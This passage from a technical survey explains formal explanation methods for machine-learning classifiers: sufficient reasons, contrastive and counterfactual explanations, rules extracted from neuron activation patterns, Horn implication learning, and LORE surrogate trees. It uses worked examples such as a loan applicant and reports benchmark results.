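This duality comes from research on faulty devices. In the 1980s, Raymond Reiter studied conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working given the observed fault. He proved that the possible diagnoses, the smallest sets of broken components that would explain the fault, are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* applies this result to classifiers. Each statement "this feature has the instance's value" corresponds to a component, and the requirement "the class is not c" corresponds to the observed fault. Together, the statements contradict the requirement. A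 smallest set of statements that still contradicts it is a sufficient reason, and a smallest set whose withdrawal removes the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

A feature is therefore a contrastive explanation on its own exactly if it occurs in every sufficient reason. Marques-Silva adds that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly if it occurs in some contrastive explanation. For the loan applicant, neither kind of explanation includes the amount, which has no effect on the decision, or the number of open loans, although each one lowers her score by ten points. The set {income, open loans} is not a contrastive explanation because a pay rise is enough without paying off the loan. Paying it off would, however, reduce the income she needs from £45,000 to £35,000. Contrastive explanations ignore the size of a change, so a bank that relied on them alone would never mention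 her loan.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* proves the duality for basic contrastive explanations but not for targeted ones. The duality also requires exact answers about which sets are sufficient. Some fast methods for large models are conservative and miss certain sufficient sets. The features outside a missed set then look contrastive, although changing them cannot change the class. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* therefore requires a direct check of the original model instead of deriving contrastive explanations from its conservative version of sufficiency. Running the classifier once is enough to check a witness.

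### Listing all the explanations

In principle, we could find all the contrastive explanations first and then compute their hitting sets. It is usually more efficient to look for both kinds of explanation at the same time, with a procedure adapted from MARCO, an algorithm for analysing contradictory constraints. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far that does not contain any sufficient reason already found.
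2. Ask the reasoner whether fixing these features guarantees the class.
3. If it does, record the set as a sufficient reason. If not, the reasoner returns an input with another class. Remove unnecessary features from the set on which this input differs from the instance, and record the result as a contrastive explanation.

For (1, 1, 1), the run could look like this:

| Round | Features to fix | Is the class guaranteed? | New explanation |
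|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No, for example (0, 0, 0) | Contrastive: {x2, x3} |
| 2 | x2 | No, for example (0, 1, 0) | Contrastive: {x1, x3} |
| 3 | x3 | Yes | Sufficient: {x3} |
| 4 | x1, x2 | Yes | Sufficient: {x1, x2} |

In the first round, the input (0, 0, 0) differs from the instance on all three features. Changing x1 is unnecessary because (1, 0, 0) is also in class 0, so {x2, x3} remains. After the fourth round, every set that hits both contrastive explanations contains a sufficient reason already found, so the search is complete.

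If the procedure always picks a hitting set with the fewest features, the first sufficient reason it finds is one of the shortest. The deletion algorithm does not guarantee this. Bassan, Amir and colleagues note that finding a shortest sufficient reason through contrastive explanations is often more efficient than searching for one directly.

The number of explanations can be a problem. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) points out that contrastive explanations with no features in common lead to exponentially many sufficient reasons. For example, if there are ten contrastive explanations of two features each, a sufficient reason has to include one feature from each pair, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

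Real models have been less extreme. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* reports a test on six datasets, using ensembles with 50 trees per class. Predictions about people's income had an average of 9.4 sufficient reasons and 11.9 contrastive explanations per person, and finding them all took 1.4 seconds. German credit applications were the hardest, with averages of 59.2 and 66.8. Listing both kinds for one application took about 750 solver calls and 17 seconds.

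Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists, some with more than 2,000 rules. For each list, they found every explanation for every instance within the 30-minute limit. Most instances had a single sufficient reason but many contrastive explanations. The contrastive explanations were also much shorter, averaging at most 2.8 features per instance, compared with up to 15.8 for sufficient reasons. Short explanations are easier to read, but someone who sees only one of many won't know the alternatives.

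*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the procedure to concepts instead of pixels, and counts a set of concepts as contrastive if erasing them changes the prediction.

Contrastive explanations can also reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong features. One of the classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* had to tell real handwritten digits from fake ones made by a neural network. Many of its contrastive explanations were a single pixel at the edge of the image. The network that produced the fakes had left a few grey pixels there, which real digits seldom have, and the classifier had learned to use them to detect fakes.

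### Why one contrastive explanation can take fewer solver calls

According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, the number of calls needed to find one contrastive explanation can grow logarithmically with the number of features. With all known algorithms for finding one sufficient reason, the number of calls grows at least linearly in the worst case.

A solver can find the smallest number of feature changes that gives an instance another class by binary search. With 60 features, it first looks for an input of another class that differs from the instance on at most 30 of them. If it finds one, it tries 15, and otherwise 45. Six such calls are enough, and the resulting input shows which features change. For sufficient reasons, the solver would instead have to determine whether some set of 30 features guarantees the class. That means searching through sets of features and, for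 each set, proving that every possible input with the instance's values on those features gets the same class, which is too much for a single call of this kind.

The advantage disappears if we use the deletion algorithm for both. When Ignatiev and colleagues did this for small ReLU networks in 2026, a contrastive explanation took 28 calls on average and a sufficient reason took 25, partly because they could skip some features when computing the sufficient reason. Contrastive explanations were still faster to compute, averaging 0.06 seconds against 0.24 for an ordinary sufficient reason. This is probably because most checks for a contrastive explanation end as soon as the solver finds one suitable input. Freeing a feature from a sufficient reason requires a proof that no such input exists.

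### An earlier result about whole classes

So far, the sufficient reasons have all applied to a single instance. A year before the 2020 paper on "why?" and "why not?", Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a similar result for whole classes in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They considered minimal conditions that guarantee a given class for any input, and called those that guarantee a different class "counterexamples". In the three-feature classifier, the conditions for class 1 are x3 = 1 alone, or x1 = 1 together with x2 = 1. The counterexamples are x1 = 0 with x3 = 0, and x2 = 0 with x3 = 0.

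They proved that every condition for a class "breaks" every counterexample to it, meaning that the two require different values for at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could meet both and would have to be in two classes at once. One can therefore compute all the counterexamples from all the conditions, and the other way round.

This result concerns the values of features as well as the features themselves, unlike the duality for a single instance. It explains why switching both x1 and x2 in (1, 0, 0) does not change the class. The switch breaks the instance's only sufficient reason, but the new input meets another condition for class 0. Geibinger and colleagues stress that contrastive explanations are tied to the actual case, so counterexamples replace them at the level of classes.

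Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva define an adversarial example as the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is wrong. To find it, they pick the counterexample closest to the instance and copy its values into the instance, leaving the other features unchanged.

For a demonstration, they trained neural networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 6, in images with only black and white pixels. They chose a patch of 20 pixels in an image of a 5 and kept the rest of the image fixed. Any one of the 20 pixels being black was enough to guarantee the prediction "5". The only counterexample, with all 20 pixels white, was classified as a 6. Someone who knew only one of the 20 conditions and turned that pixel white would not have changed the prediction. The small patch kept the computation manageable, since the number of conditions and counterexamples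 can grow exponentially.

### All the nearest inputs in another class

A contrastive explanation comes with a single witness, from which we may learn little about other inputs. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of explanation. The first draws on how the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) analysed sentences such as "if she had earned more, she would have got the loan". In their account, this sentence is true if she gets the loan in all the possible worlds that are closest to ours among those where she earns more.

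Liu and Lorini applied this idea to classifiers in 2023. The possible worlds are the inputs, the actual world is the instance, and the distance is L0, the number of features that differ. Ignatiev and colleagues define the closest-world counterfactual as all the inputs in another class at the smallest distance from the instance, joined by "or". For (1, 0, 0), these inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Leaving out the unchanged values gives "if x2 or x3 were 1, the class would be 1".

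This is true of the closest worlds but not of every input, so a person who reads the sentence as a general rule would be misled. The input (0, 1, 0) also has x2 = 1 and is in class 0, but it is not one of the closest worlds because it is two changes away from the instance.

A list of all the nearest inputs can also be extremely long. The loan applicant could get the loan by changing only her income, to £45,000 or any higher amount. Under L0 distance, £10 million is as near as £45,000. If income can take any value, the list is infinite, so we would have to summarise it as an interval. Finding the shortest formula for a finite list is another very hard computational problem, and the algorithm has to produce the list first.

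### A change that works for a whole region

The second kind is the conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp). It has three parts:

- The features to change, γ.
- A witness y, which differs from the instance v only on features in γ and gives their new values.
- The support δ, which contains the unchanged features that have to stay fixed.

Together, γ and δ guarantee that every input x with xᵢ = yᵢ for each feature in γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature in δ is in the new class q, whatever values the remaining features take. As with contrastive explanations, γ must not contain any unnecessary features.

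The two kinds of explanation are identical if we consider only γ. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every contrastive explanation can serve as the γ of a CFXp. This holds because we can always put all the unchanged features into the support, which leaves the witness as the only input. A guarantee that covers only the witness is worthless, so the algorithm has to find a support that leaves as many features free as possible.

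It does this in two stages. The first stage finds a contrastive explanation β and a witness y. The second stage treats y as a new instance and finds a sufficient reason for y's class that contains all of β. The features in this reason that are not in β form the support. The table shows a run for (1, 0, 0), starting from the witness (1, 1, 1), which differs from the original instance on x2 and x3.

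| Stage | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the class change with x1 = 1? | Yes, for example (1, 1, 1) | x1 need not change |
| 1 | With x1 = 1 and x3 = 0? | Yes, (1, 1, 0) | x3 need not change |
| 1 | With x1 = 1, x3 = 0 and x2 = 0? | No, this is the instance | x2 has to change |
| 2 | Do x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 guarantee class 1? | No, for example (0, 1, 0) | x1 has to stay at 1 |
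| 2 | Do x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 guarantee class 1? | Yes | x3 is free |

The result is "set x2 to 1, keep x1 at 1, and x3 does not matter", which covers the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The order of the features matters here too. If the first stage tries to fix x2 before x3, the algorithm finds the witness (1, 0, 1) instead, and the second stage then finds that x3 = 1 is enough on its own. This CFXp has an empty support and covers all four inputs with x3 = 1, so it is the more useful of the two.

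The second stage did not test whether x2 could be free. It never has to test the features in β. Because β is minimal, undoing any of its changes returns the witness to the original class, so every sufficient reason the algorithm could reach must keep all of these changes. Skipping the tests saves solver calls, and the guarantee always includes the complete change.

Ignatiev and colleagues add an optional step between the two stages that replaces the witness with one further from the decision boundary. The loan applicant's case shows why this can help. If the witness has an income of £45,000, she has exactly the 35 points she needs. The amount and the number of pets can take any value, but a second open loan would get the application rejected, so "open loans" has to be in the support. If the number of open loans can never be higher than three, an income of £65,000 would give her at least 35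 points however many she had, and the support would be empty. This stronger guarantee requires a pay rise of £35,000 instead of £15,000.

### Closest worlds and CFXps on real data

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on the same tree ensembles and the same 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets that they used for sufficient reasons, with a limit of 300 seconds per prediction. Tree ensembles suit the closest-world counterfactual because their thresholds divide each feature into finitely many intervals, so the list of nearest inputs is finite, with one entry for each combination of intervals.

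The search for all the nearest inputs ran out of time on 428 predictions, or 11%. The other 3,327 searches found between 1 and 17,697 inputs, with a mean of 118 and a median of 19. The median time was 2.2 seconds, but the mean was 52 seconds, even with each unfinished search counted as 300 seconds. Computing a CFXp never ran out of time and took 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of 0.5 seconds. The average is close to the sum of the times for one contrastive explanation (0.8 seconds) and one sufficient reason (1.5 seconds), as expected, since the algorithm computes one of each.

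The difference in speed is not surprising, because one search lists every nearest input while the other finds a single set of changes and guarantees only that none of them is unnecessary. The witness of a CFXp may therefore not be among the nearest inputs. The complete list took only a couple of seconds for half the predictions, and someone who wants to see all the nearest inputs in another class may find that worth the wait. However, the list has 118 entries on average, so few people would read all of it.

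Ignatiev and colleagues computed CFXps for their small ReLU networks, using the same 3,755 inputs. All the computations finished, taking 0.3 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. They did not attempt the closest-world search for neural networks, whose inputs can take any value within a range.

| | Tree ensembles | ReLU networks | ReLU networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features to change (mean / median) | 2.0 / 1 | 2.1 / 1 | 2.1 / 1 |
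| Features to keep fixed (mean / median) | 8.2 / 7 | 20.6 / 17 | 19.3 / 16 |
| Share of features that are free (mean) | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| CFXps that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

A typical CFXp changes a single feature in both tree ensembles and neural networks, but the support requires a person to keep about eight other features fixed for a tree ensemble and about 20 for a neural network. More than a fifth of the networks' CFXps had no free features and so guaranteed nothing beyond the witness. This was partly because 35% of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the smallest additional change could reverse the prediction. Moving the witness away from the boundary nearly halved the share of CFXps without free features, but it shortened the average support by only about one feature. The support stayed long because it is part of a sufficient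 reason, and sufficient reasons for these networks are long.

The figure for tree ensembles is also inflated, because many of the free features are ones that the model never uses. The clearest case is "promoters", a dataset of DNA sequences with 58 features, of which the trained ensemble uses only one. On average 98.3% of the features are free, but the one that the ensemble uses never is. If we count only features that the ensembles use, the average share of free features across all the datasets falls from 58.3% to 48.9%. That still leaves a substantial region, but the share varies widely between datasets. It is zero for "promoters" and otherwise ranges from 20.6% for a dataset called "twonorm" to 71.5% for one about divorce.

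Keeping a feature fixed may be no easier than changing it. Someone who needs two years to raise her income will also be two years older by then, and may have moved house or changed jobs. If her age is in the support, the guarantee no longer applies, although the classifier may well approve her anyway. The longer the support, the more likely she is to lose the guarantee. For small tree ensembles, a CFXp can cover many of the ways a person's circumstances might change in the meantime, but for the neural networks tested so far, it often applies only if one feature changes and almost all the others stay fixed.

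## Implications found in hidden neurons and by questioning the model

A sufficient reason explains one prediction, and for neural networks it often covers little more than the instance itself. Implications that cover thousands of inputs would save computation, because people could reuse them to produce examples for many instances. Researchers have looked for such implications in the hidden neurons of a network, and have also inferred them from models' outputs on carefully chosen inputs.

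### Inputs that switch on the same neurons

A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is 0. Inputs that switch the same neurons on and off go through the same calculation inside the network. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) used this to find implications of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the prediction is class c". Neurons not included in the implication can be on or off.

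The toy network takes two numbers, x1 and x2. In the first layer, neuron A outputs x1 − x2 and neuron B outputs x1 + x2. In the second layer, neuron C outputs 0.5A − 0.2B and neuron D outputs −0.5A + 0.1B. Any neuron whose result is negative outputs 0 instead. The network predicts class 1 if C is greater than D, and class 2 if D is greater.

If A is on and B is off, C equals 0.5A, which is positive, and D is 0. The implication "if A is on and B is off, the class is 1" is therefore exact.

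| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (0, −1) | on | off | 1 |
| (1, 0) | on | on | 1 |
| (4, 3) | on | on | 2 |
| (0, 1) | off | on | 2 |

The first two inputs follow the pattern, so each can serve as a similar example for the other. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both break the pattern by switching B on, but only (4, 3) changes the class. The input (1, 0) stays in class 1 because it follows a second pattern for that class, with C on and D off. As with sufficient reasons, breaking one pattern does not change the class if another pattern for it still holds. We therefore have to run the network on an input outside a pattern to find out whether it is a contrastive example.

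The pattern with C on and D off covers all three class 1 inputs in the table, while the pattern for A and B covers only two. Patterns in later layers tend to group more inputs. On handwritten digits, patterns that fixed all the neurons up to some layer grouped images that looked alike, while patterns in a single later layer grouped the same digit written in different ways. But Gopinath and colleagues warn against using layers too close to the output, because a pattern there may give little information beyond the prediction itself.

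Patterns that fix all the earlier neurons describe convex regions, so the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. If the implication is exact, every point on that line is a similar example. However, these regions can be tiny. In a network for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, one pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 of the recorded inputs, all with the advice "clear of conflict". A verifier proved a narrower version of this rule within five minutes. It also proved 3,600 convex patterns derived from it, but these covered only 5,532 recorded inputs, fewer than two each on average.

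### How Prophecy extracts and proves rules

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that automates the method. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and record which neurons in a chosen layer are on, or their exact values.
2. Label each input with the output property of interest, such as the predicted class.
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label from the recorded neurons.
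4. Keep the paths through the tree on which all the recorded inputs have the same label. Each path is a rule.
5. Test the rules on separate data.
6. For a given class, take the rule that covers the most training inputs and try to prove it.

The tree splits on hidden neurons, whereas the better-known surrogate trees split on input features. After the fourth step, a rule has no exceptions in the data used to find it, but it may have exceptions in other data. Most rules fail the test in the fifth step.

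The proof in the sixth step has limits too. The tool records the smallest and largest values of each pixel, and of each neuron in the layer, across the training images that the rule covers. A verifier called Marabou then searches within these ranges for an input on which another class scores higher. If there is none, the implication holds for every input within the ranges, but it isn't guaranteed for an image with even one pixel outside them. If Marabou finds an exception or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer's values to those of one training image, and then the pixels as well. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one image, whose class is already known. A "proved" rule may therefore have been proved for a large region or for only one image.

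For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the paper gives these two rules:

| | Rule for 5 | Rule for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 10 | 32 |
| Training images covered | 4,332 | 917 |
| Correctly recognised images of the digit covered, new data | 78.2% | 18.4% |
| Precision on new data | 100% | 94.7% |
| Proved against | All nine other digits | Six of the nine |
| Time for the proof | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |

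The rule for 5 looks much better, but it comes from a layer with one neuron for each digit. It requires a high value for 5 and sets upper limits for the other nine digits, so it nearly restates that 5 has the highest score. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and is more informative. It is only approximate, since about one in 19 of the new images it covered was not a correctly recognised 2. Marabou ran out of time on the digits 0, 1 and 3.

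Prophecy can also look for rules that predict whether the network classifies an input correctly. A verifier cannot prove these rules for all inputs, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input. Gopinath and colleagues tried such rules on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 photographs of cars and trucks and 263,168 neuron values per photograph. They extracted the rules in 81 seconds and see potential in them, but the results on new data are poor. CLIP had correctly classified 67% of the test photographs covered by the main rule for correct classifications. The reported percentages imply that the test set contained 100 correct and 49 wrong classifications, so picking photographs at random would also have given 67%. With so many neurons and so few photographs, a decision tree can easily find splits that fit the training data by chance.

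### Examples from activation patterns

The 2025 case studies extract, test and prove rules but do not generate examples from them. Gopinath and colleagues generated examples in several ways in 2019. For a convex pattern, they calculated a range for each pixel such that any image whose pixels all fall within their ranges follows the pattern and so serves as a similar example. They also applied this method to an image of a 1 that the network had mistaken for a 2. This produced many more images that the network misclassified in the same way, which developers can study or use to retrain it.

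For the drone network, a deletion algorithm identified which features of one input were needed to guarantee its pattern. The speeds of both aircraft did not matter at a certain distance and certain angles, so changing them gives similar examples. Domain experts confirmed that this was a valid and previously unknown property of the network. The method preserves the whole pattern, not just the class, so it may fix more features than a sufficient reason would.

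When a verifier refutes a rule, it returns an input that follows the rule's pattern but gets a different class, which can serve as a contrastive example. Gopinath and colleagues show several such images next to the originals and call them potential adversarial examples. The verifier does not look for the smallest change, so other contrastive examples may be closer to the original.

### Learning rules from counterexamples

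The second approach doesn't need access to the neurons. It describes all the inputs in a class by Horn implications, which have several conditions and one conclusion, such as "if a and b, then c", where each letter is a feature that an input either has or lacks. The conclusion can also be "impossible", when the conditions never occur together in the class. Each Horn implication gives an implication about the prediction. For example, if all inputs in class 0 with a and b also have c, an input with a and b but without c must be in another class.

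The closure of a set of features under some implications is the set obtained by applying the implications until they add nothing new. Given "if a, then b" and "if b, then c", the closure of {a} is {a, b, c}. This means "if a, then c" follows from the other two implications and need not be listed. An implication basis is a list of true implications from which all other true ones follow.

*On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) explains an algorithm by Angluin, Frazier and Pitt that uses two kinds of query to find a basis with as few implications as possible. A membership query checks whether an input is in the class, which we can answer by running the model. An equivalence query checks whether the current list of implications describes the class correctly. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, an input on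 which the list and the model disagree.

Take class 0 of the classifier that predicts class 1 if (x1 AND x2) OR x3 is true. The algorithm starts with an empty list, which allows every input. The run could look like this:

| Counterexample (in class 1) | Membership query | Combinations listed as impossible in class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | None | x1 with x2 and x3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) is in class 1 | x2 with x3 |
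| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) is in class 1 | x3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) is in class 0 | x3; x1 with x2 |

The algorithm checks which conditions each counterexample shares with an existing implication. In the third round, the only shared condition is x3. An input with x3 alone is still in class 1, so the algorithm drops x2 from the implication. In the fourth round, the counterexample shares no condition with the implication, and the input with no features belongs to class 0, so the algorithm keeps the old implication and adds a new one, which completes the list. For the instance (1, 0, 0), the second implication directly gives a contrastive example, (1, 1, 0).

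A counterexample can also show that the list is too strict. Suppose a model accepts plausible patient records, and the list contains "pregnant is impossible" because the model rejected a record of a pregnant man. When the model accepts a pregnant woman, the algorithm weakens the implication to "if pregnant, then female". *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for learning formal languages, where each counterexample shows that the hypothesis is either too restrictive or too general.

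### Why Horn implications lose disjunctions

In a class that Horn implications can describe exactly, the features that two members share always form another member. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are both in class 0 and share no features, so (0, 0, 0) must be in class 0 too. This is an easy way to generate additional similar examples.

Class 1 of the same classifier does not have this property. It contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which also share no features, but (0, 0, 0) is in class 0. The rule that excludes (0, 0, 0) from class 1 is "x1 or x3 must be 1", and a Horn implication can't have "or" in its conclusion. The best Horn approximation is the Horn envelope, which consists of all the Horn implications that are true of the class. Class 1 has only trivial ones, such as "if x1, then x1", so its envelope allows all eight inputs.

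An envelope is more useful for other classes, but even an exact one can wrongly include inputs that are outside the class, though it never excludes inputs that belong. A generated example that violates any of its implications has therefore certainly left the class, but one that satisfies them all may still be outside it.

The original algorithm may also run forever on such a class, because no Horn implication can exclude (0, 0, 0) without excluding real members. To solve this, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, use a version that keeps a list of the members found so far. If a counterexample consists of exactly the features that some of those members share, the algorithm stores it as an individual exception. This version always finishes, and it is fast if there are few exceptions, but the time can grow exponentially if there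 are many.

Other algorithms can handle the disjunction. In this classifier, switching a feature on never moves an input out of class 1. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes an efficient algorithm for such classifiers, which uses membership queries to find the conditions for class 1 one at a time. For instance, starting from (1, 1, 1), it can switch off x1 and then x2 without changing the class, which leaves x3 as one condition.

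### What "probably approximately correct" promises

Running a model answers a membership query, but an equivalence query concerns every possible input. According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), answering one is almost always infeasible. Researchers therefore usually test the list on random inputs and accept it if they find no disagreement.

The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the list and the target differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Borchmann and colleagues calculate that this requires (i + log₂(1/δ))/ε random inputs, rounded up, for the i-th equivalence query. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the first query requires 44 inputs and the tenth requires 134.

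The guarantee does not ensure that any particular rule is correct. In one run with these settings, the algorithm had to learn which regions 13 airlines flew to. It got all the implications right except one, which stated that no airline served a certain combination of seven regions. Lufthansa served all seven, but the random sample had missed it. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm wrongly concluded that no airline flew to the Caribbean.

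A small overall error can also be uninformative. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, and if only 1,000 of them are in the class, a list that excludes every input is wrong for 0.1%. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, therefore propose a stricter measure, which requires the closures under the learned list and under the true envelope to be identical for all but a share ε of the possible sets of features.

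When we explain one prediction, errors near the instance matter most, and a list of implications that is accurate on average may be wrong there. The PAC guarantee also holds for other sampling distributions, so we could draw most of the random inputs from the instance's neighbourhood. Either way, we should run the model on each example before showing it to anyone. Borchmann and colleagues learn implications but do not use them to generate similar or contrastive examples.

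### Rules from language models

Blum and colleagues tested their approach on four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from several years ago that fill gaps in sentences. Each test sentence gave a person's period of birth, continent and occupation but left out the pronoun. For each membership query, they checked whether the model's choice of "he" or "she" matched a given gender. They ran an adapted version of the original Horn algorithm ten times on each model, with up to 200 equivalence queries per run.

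Five rules appeared in every run for all four models: women are not priests, mathematicians, footballers or bankers, and men are not nurses. Direct tests of the models' pronoun choices revealed the same stereotypes. A run with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours on average. However, each person had at most one value per attribute, which allows only 6 × 10 × 11 × 3 = 1,980 combinations. Testing them all would have been feasible and would have shown for certain whether the rules had exceptions. The study therefore demonstrates the method more than it shows that these models required it. It only extracted rules and did not use them to generate examples.

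Some later work has extracted automata instead, which describe sequences rather than fixed sets of features. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) covers automata from 3,200 networks, and *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) covers probabilistic automata learned from language models. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) notes that Horn formulas can be learned efficiently with membership queries, which let the learner choose the inputs. With random examples alone, an efficient algorithm that outputs a Horn formula would require NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

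### Implications in the data and in the classifier

An implication that holds in the training data may not hold in the classifier. *BIRDNet* (Dash, 2026) builds neural networks from implications between pairs of features, such as "if gene a is highly active, so is gene b". It mines these implications from the training data, allowing exceptions in at most 5% of cases, and gives each a hidden neuron connected only to its two features. On six biomedical datasets, the networks came within 0.02 of the best conventional model on AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases and is 1 for a perfect ranking.

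One rule for breast tumours is that if STARD3 is highly active, so is GRB7. Both genes lie in a region of the genome that HER2-positive tumours often have in extra copies, so the rule makes biological sense. But the rule does not include the class, and only 55% of the tumours that activated its neuron were of the HER2 type. The neuron also doesn't test the implication. It starts with positive weights for both genes, so it responds most strongly when both are highly active, but the implication also holds whenever STARD3 is not highly active.

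Dash also trained networks in which the neurons joined random pairs of genes. These networks predicted as well as or better than those built from mined implications on every dataset, for example with an AUROC of 0.970 compared with 0.947 on the breast tumours. The mined implications give the neurons a readable meaning but are not needed for accurate predictions.

Dash does not generate examples, but the implications could be used to judge whether an example is realistic, much as Yu and colleagues used mined rules to exclude impossible inputs. A tumour with high STARD3 and low GRB7 would be unusual, so it would make a poor example whatever its class. We would still need implications from the trained network to learn which changes to an example alter the prediction.

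## Rules taken from a surrogate model

A bank that buys its credit classifier from another company may be able to submit applications and read the decisions, but not see the trees or neurons inside. A reasoner then has no model to translate into constraints. Horn implications can be learned from queries alone, but they cannot describe every class. A common alternative is to train a surrogate model, usually a small decision tree, to imitate the classifier's decisions, and to take the rules from the surrogate.

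Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is an implication. It is exact for the tree, because every input that meets the conditions on the path ends up in the same leaf, but it is only approximate for the classifier when the tree is a surrogate. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for logical reasoning about decision trees, works the same way whether the tree is the classifier itself or a surrogate, but using a surrogate requires assuming that its fidelity is high. The CFXps of Ignatiev and colleagues don't require this assumption, because a reasoner proves them for the classifier itself.

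### LORE: one tree for each instance

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which trains a new tree for every instance. They reason that a classifier's decision boundary may be very complicated as a whole but is probably simple near any one input. LORE has four steps:

1. Generate neighbours of the instance, half of them with the same class and half with the other class.
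2. Train a decision tree on these neighbours, using the classifier's answers as labels.
3. Follow the instance through the tree. The conditions on its path form the factual rule.
4. Find all paths that lead to the other class, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the instance violates. These are the counterfactual rules.

Changing the instance at random would be a poor way to find neighbours. If the boundary is some distance away, almost all of them would have the same class, and the tree would have nothing to separate. LORE uses a genetic algorithm instead, which scores a population of candidates with a fitness function and builds the next generation from the best ones. It runs this search twice, with a different fitness function each time:

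- Same class: I(κ(z) = κ(v)) + (1 − d(v, z)) − I(z = v)
- Other class: I(κ(z) ≠ κ(v)) + (1 − d(v, z)) − I(z = v)

Here v is the instance, z is a candidate, and I(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d lies between 0 and 1 and combines normalised Euclidean distance for numerical features with a simple comparison of values for categorical features such as occupation.

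A candidate at a distance of 0.1 with the same class as the instance scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 in the search for the same class, but 0.9 in the search for the other class. The last term stops the instance from being chosen as its own nearest neighbour. It lowers the instance's score in the search for the same class from 2, which no real neighbour can reach, to 1.

Both searches start from copies of the instance. In each generation, LORE selects the fittest candidates, swaps some feature values between about half of them, and gives about a fifth of them random new values, favouring common ones. After ten generations it has 1,000 neighbours in total, many close to the boundary.

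Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a tree for loan decisions. The applicant is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "if age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, refuse". Four paths lead to approval:

| Conditions for approval | Conditions the applicant violates |
|---|---|
| Age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | Income |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | Job |
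| Age > 25, job = other, income ≤ 1,500 | Age, job |
| Age > 25, income > 1,500 | Age, income |

The rules for a higher income and for a different job tie for the fewest violated conditions, with one each, so LORE returns both. (The paper gives "deny" as the conclusion of both rules, which must be a mistake because its text says that the paths lead to the opposite decision.) To turn a rule into an example, LORE changes only the features that violate it, moving numeric ones just past the threshold. This gives a 22-year-old clerk with an income just above 900, and a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800.

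Counting conditions, like L0 distance, ignores the size of a change, so a rule requiring an income of 90,000 would still tie with the change of job.

The factual rule also gives similar examples, such as a 24-year-old clerk with an income of 850. Its conditions are ranges, so it can cover more inputs than a sufficient reason.

Trees suit this purpose better than the weighted sums of LIME, an older method that also fits a surrogate near the instance. For one credit applicant, LIME gave the duration of the loan a weight of 0.11, meaning that a longer loan would have made the other class 0.11 more likely on average. The weight doesn't show how much longer the loan would have to be to change the prediction. LORE's rules for the same applicant show that the tree's prediction would be reversed if the credit amount were 836 or less, or if the credit history were "all paid back".

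### How often the tree is right

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues ran tests on three public datasets, adult (income), compas (reoffending) and german (credit). On each one, they trained a support vector machine, a random forest with 100 trees and a neural network, then explained the predictions for the held-out fifth of the data. The table gives the average agreement between tree and classifier, where 1 is perfect. The last column is for trees trained on the 100 nearest test cases and some random inputs.

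| Measure | Inputs on which tree and classifier should agree | LORE | Random neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The neighbours used to train the tree | 0.993 | 0.904 |
| Hit | The instance | 0.962 | 0.946 |
| Local fidelity | Inputs that the factual rule covers | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | Inputs that the counterfactual rules cover | 0.756 | 0.712 |
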